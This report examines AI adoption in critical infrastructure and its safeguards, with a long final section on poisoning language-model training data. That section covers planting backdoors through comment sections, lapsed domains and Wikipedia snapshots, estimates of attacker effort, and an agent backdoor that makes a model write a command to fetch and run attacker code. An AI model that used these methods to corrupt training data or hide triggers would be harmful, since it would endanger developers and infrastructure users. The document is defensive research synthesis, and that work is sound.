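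Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is a fair reply to a proposal that one country stop while its rivals continue, but a much weaker one to a utility that wants another year to test a controller. An American water company does not become less secure because a Chinese one automates its pumps first. For civilian operators, the case for speed has to rest on lower costs, better service or protection from attack.

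### Learning from use

Hegseth also argues in his memorandum that armed forces improve AI systems by using them. He wanted to put AI "in operators' hands", gather feedback "within days not years" and update the systems faster than an enemy could adapt. He saw the alternative as a long central planning process that delivers outdated technology.

A team led by Captain Ryan Hetrick, head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, worked from a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division. It built an agent that cut one of the officers' tasks from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Developers in a distant office might never have learned which steps were wasting the officers' time. Another tool, built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures measure only speed, and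 Hetrick did not report how often the tools made mistakes.

Feedback works best when mistakes are frequent, minor and easy to see. An officer who receives a garbled incident report notices at once and can complain the same day. A demand-forecasting model that fails only in a record freeze, or a model with a backdoor, may run for years with no sign of a problem.

CNAS describes an experiment that shows how good results can mislead. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course, and it succeeded every time. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. More practice on the original course would only have made everyone more confident in the agent.

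Operators can also gain experience without exposing the public to every error, as Yokogawa did by training its gas-plant agents in a simulator. A utility could run a new model alongside its existing forecaster for a winter and compare the two, while staff continue to act on the old one. The utility would learn how the model performs in real conditions, and the model's bad forecasts wouldn't affect operations. The value of field experience therefore supports starting trials early, but it doesn't require giving the system authority at that stage.

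The Army seems to accept this for its own networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that his staff monitor their AI agents, retrain them when necessary and decide task by task what each may do alone. A person oversees all of the agents' work for now, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Eubank thinks everyone should "just embrace" AI, but his method is much more cautious than the language of Hegseth's memorandum.

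### Defence against attackers who use AI

The argument most relevant to power and water companies is that attackers already have AI, so defenders need it too. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the same conference that criminals and hostile states may use AI whatever governments decide, and that defenders must stay ahead of them. Dunford, Townsend and Morell cite a 2024 warning from American agencies that Chinese hackers had hidden malicious code in communications, energy, transport and water systems for use in a future conflict. They argue that human analysts alone cannot monitor threats on this scale. Recorded incidents show that attackers do use AI, and a utility cannot choose whether it is targeted.

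Some of the best evidence for what AI can do for defenders came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project named after fuzzing (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). In fuzzing, programmers feed software vast numbers of inputs to see whether any make it crash. This finds many bugs, but it can't try every input. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, within stated limits, but until now experts took years to write one.

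Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements of what must never happen. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where a library accepts data from other software, would not crash under specified conditions. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. No human could review that much, so a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The work found hundreds of bugs, including some that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude also fixed flaws and wrote proofs for the corrected versions.

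Claude's proofs can be useful even if nobody trusts Claude, because Rocq rejects faulty proofs. People still have to trust Rocq, the description of the processor and the statement of what the software should do. But when a model adjusts a valve, the valve may move before anyone can check the decision. An operator can therefore use AI to find flaws in its software without trusting AI to run its equipment.

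The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one family of chips, RISC-V, in a simulated Linux environment, and they establish only the statement that Claude proved. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified compression program and found a bug in the unverified software that ran it. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must also first define correct behaviour. That is fairly easy for "this library must not crash" and much harder for "this water plant must respond sensibly to a storm".

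AI can also look for bugs without proving anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone and 20 when researchers gave it the rule. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the code alone. Memorisation may explain some of these results, because recent models recalled most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised. Separately, AI code review found a previously undisclosed flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could have let a chip run unverified firmware.

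Anthropic (2026) has since published the kind of accuracy figures that Khlaaf found missing in April, covering flaws its models found up to 2 November. External security firms reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. The rate for the rest could be lower if the reviewers started with the most convincing candidates, but the rate so far is high enough for maintainers to take the reports seriously.

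By the same figures, AI is finding flaws faster than maintainers are patching them, and more AI-driven searching will not solve that. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. The company blames a shortage of people to assess reports and to write and distribute patches, CyberScoop reported. Infrastructure operators then have to install each patch, which on a control network may mean waiting for a planned shutdown. Until they do, an attacker's AI might find the same flaws. Governments that want speed could do a lot by paying for maintainers and repairs.

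Defenders can also get a head start without every operator installing an AI agent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company offers vetted security professionals more of its models' hacking abilities than ordinary customers get, with three levels of access since October. The small water companies that most need help may have nobody qualified to apply, but they would still benefit when a specialist elsewhere fixed the software they run, as long as they installed the fix.

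Monitoring a live network requires more trust, because staff may overlook a real attack if the AI misses it or sends too many false alarms. Letting AI respond automatically requires even more. The Army's Project Griffin aims to develop agents that detect malicious activity and respond on their own. Such an agent has to read material that attackers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. A wrong decision on an office network might lock someone out of their email for an hour, but on a plant's control network it could disconnect the operators from a running pump.

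## The case for adoption within engineered limits

Engineers design industrial plants on the assumption that parts will fail. A boiler has a controller that regulates its pressure and a relief valve that opens mechanically if the controller lets the pressure rise too high. Many engineers, and the security agencies of several governments, want to treat AI the same way. They think an operator can use a model that makes mistakes, provided the rest of the plant catches or survives them.

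Engineered limits change what an operator has to prove. Khlaaf and her co-authors doubt that anyone can show a commercial model to be reliable enough for critical work. Supporters of engineered limits can accept that, because their case depends on how much damage the model could do if it failed completely. RAND (2026), an American research institute, similarly recommends that AI policy in general aim above all for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

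### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official version of this view is the guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security vendors, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

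Understanding AI mostly means knowing how it fails. The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. That would rule out using a chatbot to decide whether to shut down a turbine, but it leaves more room for tools that only advise, such as EPRI's alarm assistant.

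Under the second principle, an operator should first check whether established technology would do the job. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, said in its summary that operators should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It also requires false alarms to be rare.

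That last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The agencies tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults it finds. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators and ten will fail next month. A model catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy machines, which is about 50. The vendor could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, yet about five out of six alarms would be false, and maintenance staff would soon learn to ignore them.

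The agencies advise operators to avoid giving network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic to models that someone else hosts, because this information stays useful to an attacker for years. They also prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends copies of its data to an AI system that has no standing connection back. An intruder who took over the model would get the copied data but no route to the controllers. This design suits forecasting and maintenance advice. It can't work for AI that adjusts equipment, such as Yokogawa's gas-plant agents, which need a way to send commands.

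Some vendors now build AI into industrial devices, and buyers may not know it is there. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that require vendors to list a product's software components, disclose where its models run and report any sign that the AI could give bad advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts can also bar vendors from training on the plant's data and let the operator switch off AI features. These terms would help fill the documentation gaps that SANS found.

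Models also need maintenance after installation, because they become less accurate when the plant no longer resembles their training data, perhaps after engineers alter a production process. This is called model drift. The agencies advise operators to define normal behaviour, watch for outputs outside it, and set a threshold at which the plant goes back to its non-AI system. They also recommend updating models with new data. But retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, and it changes the model that the operator tested, so the operator would have to repeat at least some tests after every update.

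Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, move to realistic hardware that isn't running the plant, and only then reach the plant itself. Even so, tests may never include the rare conditions in which a model fails. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

The agencies distinguish AI that recommends an action from AI that takes it. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. AI that directly influences control needs more caution because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies want operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, and to log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell its commands from an employee's. The US military could not make that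 distinction after the 2024 airstrike in Iraq.

Finally, every AI-enabled process needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Staff need to know in advance how to bypass the model, and emergency plans need to cover attacks on it and ordinary breakdowns.

### Bounded deployment

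Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, call this approach bounded deployment. *SoK*, their review of 226 sources on AI and infrastructure security (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines it as deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, connectivity and "consequence radius". This means giving the system narrow permissions, isolating it from other networks, checking its requests before they reach any tool, requiring human approval and keeping a way to undo its changes. They recommend bounded deployment as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions.

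An assistant might rank alarms at one electrical substation but be unable to silence them. It receives copied data and has no internet access, and a mistake affects only that substation. If the operator later lets it silence low-ranked alarms, or uses it at 200 substations, the risk grows even though the model is the same. An operator therefore can't judge the risk from the model's test scores alone.

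AI Now's detailed advice on agents is close to this, since AI Now would also keep an agent that reads untrusted material away from security-critical systems. The disagreement is about what remains possible once an operator has imposed the limits, and whether the operator will keep them in place.

Bounded deployment is also less mature than the recommendation suggests. Thapa and colleagues list the design of bounded systems among six open research problems and note that many of the necessary safeguards exist only as prototypes or as tools adapted from office IT. Their evidence is thinnest on how AI failures spread between systems, to which they assigned only 23 sources, compared with 157 for new attack and defence capabilities. An operator can therefore define a model's permissions fairly precisely but be much less sure how far the effects of a mistake would spread.

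### A corrupted document in a grid control room

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company that runs an electricity transmission network. Its control room uses a vendor-supplied assistant that searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, supplier advisories and internal procedures. An adversary corrupts one of these sources. During a difficult shift, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it.

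The review doesn't specify the action, so suppose it is to open a circuit breaker on one of two parallel power lines. Each line is carrying 70 megawatts and can safely carry 100. With one line disconnected, all 140 megawatts would flow through the other. That line could overheat, or its protective equipment could disconnect it and push the load onto neighbouring lines.

The company can first stop this when the false document arrives, by restricting the assistant to an approved library in which every document has a known origin and version. If the attacker altered a supplier's advisory on its way to the library, the digital signature would no longer match and the software would reject the advisory. But if the attacker broke into the supplier and changed the advisory before the supplier signed it, the signature would be valid. As Thapa and colleagues point out, knowing where a component came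 from doesn't prove that it will behave safely.

The next opportunity comes when the assistant makes its recommendation. Thapa and colleagues want such tools to show their sources, how current they are, and whether they conflict. The operator might then see that the advice is based on a single new advisory that contradicts the company's standing procedure. The software could also send any recommendation with conflicting sources to a senior engineer. Neither measure would help much if the attacker had also changed the procedure.

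Because the assistant can only advise, its error takes effect only if the operator acts on it. Asking the assistant to double-check would be useless, since it would consult the same document. The joint guidance suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors. The operator could look at the load on both lines and see that one could not carry it all, but someone dealing with dozens of alarms may not do so.

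As a further safeguard, conventional software between the operator's command and the breaker can calculate how power would flow after the change and block any command that would overload a line. In this example, it would block the command because 140 megawatts exceeds the line's limit of 100. This is the most dependable check in the sequence because it does not need to detect the attack or assess the document. However, it covers only dangers that engineers have thought to write down, and it needs accurate information about the grid. If it used the same corrupted layout notes as the assistant, it could approve the command.

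If the breaker does open, the operator may be able to close it again before the trouble spreads. The company must also stop other tools from reusing the bad advice, so it needs a record of which tools use the same library. Staff can then quarantine the document, return to their usual procedures and contact the supplier.

Thapa and colleagues mention another possible result, a change to the settings of the equipment that disconnects faulty lines. This would be harder to catch, because a wrong setting may have no visible effect until the next fault, perhaps months later. Being able to undo the change helps only if someone notices it, for example by comparing the current settings with a trusted copy.

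Several imperfect checks can give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. If the document check, the operator and the software limit each stopped nine errors in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one error in 1,000 would get through. If the operator instead believed every document that passed the first check, the operator would catch none of the remaining errors, and one in 100 would get through. The company would therefore gain more from giving the software limit its own source of data than from adding another person to read the same recommendation.

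### Building the limits early

These safeguards are easier to install before a plant depends on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The authors think the stakes are higher now because a failed AI control system could cut off a town's power or water.

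Pendleton and colleagues note that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. The grid increasingly uses AI, and AI needs data centres that rely on electricity, water and telecommunications. A regional blackout could therefore disable the AI assistant that engineers were using to restore power, unless it ran on local machines with their own power supply. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

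The paper's remedies for AI in infrastructure are established ways of making new technology safer. Pendleton and colleagues urge federal and state government, business and non-governmental bodies to act now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They believe the present boom in AI investment can bear the cost of extra safeguards. Kolasky, one of the three, makes more specific recommendations for the facilities that AI itself relies on in a separate work, *From Code to Concrete*. He calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing them so that one failed component does not bring down the rest. Kolasky is a senior vice-president at Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk software.

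Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. Surveys suggest that it is becoming essential for forecasting and analysis but not yet for direct control. Their description is therefore somewhat premature, but the same evidence supports their view that there is still time to act.

### Voluntary advice and small utilities

CISA and ASD's ACSC state that every action in the joint guidance is voluntary, so a company under pressure to cut costs could install AI without a failsafe and break no rule in the document. Thapa and colleagues add that general principles often leave staff without specific instructions, such as when to escalate a decision or how to take a suspect model out of service.

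Binding rules exist in some places. Large power companies in North America must meet the NERC CIP cyber-security standards for systems that monitor or control the bulk electricity grid. According to Energy Central, an industry website, almost all of these standards predate generative AI and neither endorse nor prohibit it, but utilities still cannot use it wherever they like. The European Union has gone further by imposing legal duties for high-risk AI. American water companies face much weaker rules. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that attempts to strengthen security requirements for utilities, including one by the Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden, have repeatedly met legal, political and funding obstacles.

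Operators can also enforce limits through purchasing. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the British technology trade body techUK, notes that most infrastructure organisations buy AI rather than build it. A contract can turn voluntary advice into an obligation on the vendor, though this works best for large customers. A water company serving 3,000 people has little power to demand special terms from a multinational supplier.

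Small utilities would also struggle to do what the agencies recommend. Few have a spare control system for testing or a specialist who can investigate a drifting model. techUK suggests that suppliers and buyers reuse evidence about a product, so that customers do not each pay for the same assessment. Shared evidence would cover the product's general behaviour, but someone would still have to check how it works with each plant's pumps and sensors.

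The cheapest option for many small operators is to use less AI. The guidance allows for this by advising them to consider established technology first. A utility with two technicians could use an AI assistant to search its manuals and keep AI away from its controllers. It would still need protection from attackers who use AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants and includes stronger basic cyber-security among its priorities for Congress and the administration. Such security would help small utilities whether or not they buy AI.

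### Operators who trust the machine too much

Human approval is the safeguard most exposed to pressure. In the grid example, the operator accepts bad advice because it looks like normal procedure and the operator has little time to check it. Thapa and colleagues say that automation bias long predates foundation models, but that these models' persuasive outputs make it harder to know when to trust them. They distinguish between having the authority to overrule a machine and being able to use that authority in time.

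According to the joint guidance, staff who rely too much on AI may miss a danger because the AI missed it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A more accurate model could make both problems worse. An operator who has not seen a bad recommendation for two years is less alert than one who sees them every week, and has had no practice at spotting them.

Supporters of engineered limits respond by relying less on human approval alone. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the minutes people spend interpreting an alert and getting permission to act. If a pump will be damaged in two minutes and approval takes five, approval comes too late to prevent the damage. The operator then needs an automatic limit, or should keep AI out of that task.

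Where staff do have time to judge an AI system's recommendations, companies could test whether they are doing so by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations into training exercises and counting how many the staff reject. A low rejection rate would show that approval had become a formality. Such tests partly answer AI Now's objection to human approval, but its main point still holds, because a person clicking "accept" is weak evidence of safety unless the company has tested how that person performs under pressure.

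### Limits that loosen over time

When a tool works well, people are tempted to give it more autonomy. A grid company might begin with an assistant that only recommends switching actions, then let it prepare the commands, and later let it carry out routine ones without approval. Each change would save time, and months without an accident would seem to justify the next. Tamara Kneese was thinking of this kind of expansion when she doubted that Diablo Canyon would stop at document search.

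RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* warns that lost skills and dependence on outside providers can build up unnoticed until something breaks. There is no widely adopted method for tracking this. RAND's European arm is developing one with the UK AI Security Institute, using detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors. The method will measure how exposed organisations are to AI, what makes them fragile, and how well prepared they are.

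In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert Lee (2026) blames boards, executives and investors for some of the pressure to adopt AI quickly, which leaves less time for testing. He wants companies to monitor their industrial networks properly before they add more AI. Otherwise, they may be unable to tell whether an accident was caused by an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. He also asks what would happen if an AI supplier collapsed in a market crash and its product suddenly became unavailable.

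Lee has a commercial interest in this advice because he is chief executive and co-founder of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, he says his observations come partly from the company's customers. Dragos found that organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, against 42 across the industry. Part of that gap may be because companies that pay for thorough monitoring also have larger security teams. The figures also do not measure how AI systems perform. His argument about investigating accidents is sound without them, because investigators cannot reconstruct a command that no system recorded.

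An operator can keep limits from eroding by treating every new permission as a new system, with its own tests and a named approver. It can also switch the AI off on a planned date and run the plant without it. Lee and the CSIRO researchers want operators to preserve the ability to run without AI, but few respondents in the SANS survey thought they could operate manually for long. If a plant can't get through a planned exercise without its AI, its managers have already given the system more authority than their written limits allow.

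## Can an outsider corrupt a model through its training data?

Data poisoning is sabotage that happens before an operator buys a model, and its effects carry over to everything later built on the model. Engineered limits protect the operator whether the model fails through sabotage or by accident.

Researchers have shown that a small amount of planted text can put a backdoor into a language model. Their models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and in the main experiments they added the planted text to the training data themselves. None of them traced an attack from a post on the open web to a misbehaving commercial model.

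### From a web page to a training set

The developer of a foundation model usually starts with a crawl, using software to download web pages in bulk. Software then strips out menus and adverts, removes duplicates, and discards pages that are in the wrong language or score badly on a quality test. The developer splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model on them.

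Research on poisoning long assumed that an attacker could get material into this process. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image collections were lists of web addresses, so each user had to download the pictures themselves. Some addresses had lapsed, and anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model mislabelled a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

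They also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. A vandal could change an article just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the false text even after editors corrected the live page. The researchers estimated that false text could have entered the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as bans on repeat offenders. They made no edits themselves. They also searched two image collections for signs that anyone had exploited lapsed addresses, and found none.

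These results are now mostly of historical interest. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who added checks against swapped images to six of the data sets. Wikipedia is also a tiny part of modern training data. It makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection.

Comment sections give outsiders access to much more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of Dolma 3. They replaced comments in saved copies with their own text and processed the copies with Dolma 3's tools:

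- 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments.
- 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived when the software extracted the text.
- 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that number. Their 0.13 per cent estimate covers only one set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites would block a bot from posting. Planting documents through adverts did not work, because the crawler saves a page before its adverts load.

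### How a backdoor forms and why tests miss it

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a passage, and each adjustment to its weights makes the correct token more likely. If a few hundred documents contain the same unusual phrase followed by the behaviour an attacker wants, each document strengthens the link between the two. Clean text may do little to weaken that link because the phrase rarely appears there, and later training on clean examples can leave it in place for the same reason.

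Developers normally test a model by giving it questions and scoring the answers. A backdoored model can answer all the questions correctly, since none contains the trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion sequences of just three tokens.

More ordinary testing doesn't solve this. If a model handles 10,000 typical requests correctly, engineers can estimate how often it will fail on similar requests. But an attacker chooses a trigger that typical requests don't include.

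### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a model's initial training, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

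The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times to allow for chance.

The team chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model was meant to write gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Gibberish would be a nuisance in a chatbot and could be worse in a control room, but it wouldn't steal a password or open a valve. The behaviour was useful for research because the team could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions.

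The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models where the backdoor worked.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt.

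Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another harmless backdoor, which made an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, regardless of how much clean text they were trained on. A poisoned version scored about the same as the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

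### An agent that writes a harmful command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more dangerous behaviour in agents they built to carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent write a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

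The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, was poison. That would be roughly 500,000 documents if they averaged about 200 tokens each, as they did in the team's smaller-dose runs.

The models then went through three stages of clean training, learning first from examples of good answers, then from comparisons between safer and less safe answers, and finally by trial and error on tasks that software could check. The backdoor survived all three stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third.

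That 92.7 per cent counts any success in 32 attempts. The researchers gave the agent each of about 1,000 requests 32 times, and a request counted as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. The rate for a single attempt was much lower, and both figures depended heavily on the trigger:

| Trigger (4-billion-parameter model) | Any success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
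| Ordinary text that the target's own computers might supply | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| A rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The middle column is more relevant to an attacker who can wait for many uses of the agent, while the last column helps a manager judge what will happen the next time a request contains the trigger. The 50.9 per cent in the last column is an average over requests that differed widely in how often the backdoor worked. On about 7 per cent of requests it failed in all 32 attempts, which would almost never happen if every request had a 50.9 per cent chance on each attempt.

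The ordinary trigger is more worrying because the attacker needs no access to the victim's computers. However, the tests may exaggerate its advantage over the rare string. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a plausible step. The researchers tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing any request to download or install something.

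Ordinary testing would have given a buyer little warning. The different versions of the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test tasks, the poisoned models wrote the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, while unpoisoned models never wrote it.

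Hu and colleagues measured what the agents wrote, not how often a real computer would have been compromised. An agent without internet access, for example, could write the command but couldn't download the program.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

If the training data is large, an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents has to plant far less text than one who needs a fixed share of the data. The table compares the 420,000 tokens that were enough to make a model produce gibberish with the 0.1 per cent share that Hu and colleagues used. The last row is a hypothetical larger model.

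| Total training text | 420,000 tokens as a share | 0.1 per cent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 12 million |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.00042% | 100 million |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 260 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.0000042% | 10 billion |

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to corrupt a model, a larger data set helps the attacker because it draws on more pages that could contain poison. Adding clean data makes the attack harder if the attacker must instead poison a fixed share of the data set.

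The harmful command needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish. Hu and colleagues never saw the command in five runs with 250 documents, but those documents were short and totalled only about 50,000 tokens. Their run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total that reliably produced gibberish. With the rare trigger, the largest model wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of requests, and in only 0.07 per cent of single attempts.

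The number of documents alone didn't decide the outcome either. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. The poisoned share fell steadily from 0.07 per cent for the smallest model to 0.01 per cent for the largest, so a fixed share doesn't explain the results. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance may account for much of the difference.

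Other kinds of poisoning do seem to depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that gave them a hidden liking for a particular country, religion or politician. When 40 per cent of the examples were poisoned, the attack worked about as well with 5,000 examples in total as with 10,000. A likely reason is that a general preference has no trigger to set it apart, so clean examples can dilute it.

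An attacker might also want to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures this damage as the percentage rise in perplexity on clean text. The damage (Δ) follows the formula Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory where everything changes smoothly, a equals 2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. In the experiments, the values of a were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. Operators have less to fear from this kind of attack, because ordinary tests can detect the damage.

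The 250-document result is therefore strong evidence about simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt larger models or produce more complex behavior.

### What may not carry over to frontier models

Experiments on small models have produced conflicting results about how vulnerability changes with model size. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the success rate over 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. The team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but has not tested any.

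Graf and colleagues found the opposite after clean fine-tuning. They had planted a preference for one brand over its rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Their poison had no trigger, so the fine-tuning may have diluted it more easily. The effect of size may also vary by attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of published attacks in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

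Another reason for caution is that Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both put their documents directly into the training data, so the poison never had to get past a developer's filters. Gibberish is probably among the easier kinds of poison to filter out. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this destroyed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal language. The most effective poison for the harmful command was also written in ordinary prose.

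Combining the studies gives a rough estimate of the effort. If 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try to post on about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a data set. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1 per cent share would be 50 million documents of that length and require about 38 billion attempts. No one could plausibly do that through comment sections, so an attacker would need either an attack that works with far fewer documents or a more effective way to insert them.

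Attackers also don't know what a developer will collect. The developer may skip a site, download it before the poison appears or discard it as a duplicate. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than writing the documents, and notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The attacker must also guess how the developer will train the model afterwards. Many developers add a stage that focuses on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether a backdoor would survive it. The attacker would usually have to wait for the finished product to find out.

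Developers who publish their data sources and filters are easier targets, because an attacker can study them and test poisoned data against the same filters in advance. Models for less widely used languages may also be more exposed, since an attacker needs less text to make up a large part of what is available.

### How well defences work

The checks against swapped images work well but can discard much of a collection. The maintainer publishes a digital fingerprint of each picture, and the user's software rejects any picture that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a collection that originally had 3.3 million images. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. The other 1.8 million had changed, in many cases probably because a website had resized or compressed them. The user would lose all 1.8 million to keep out a few malicious images.

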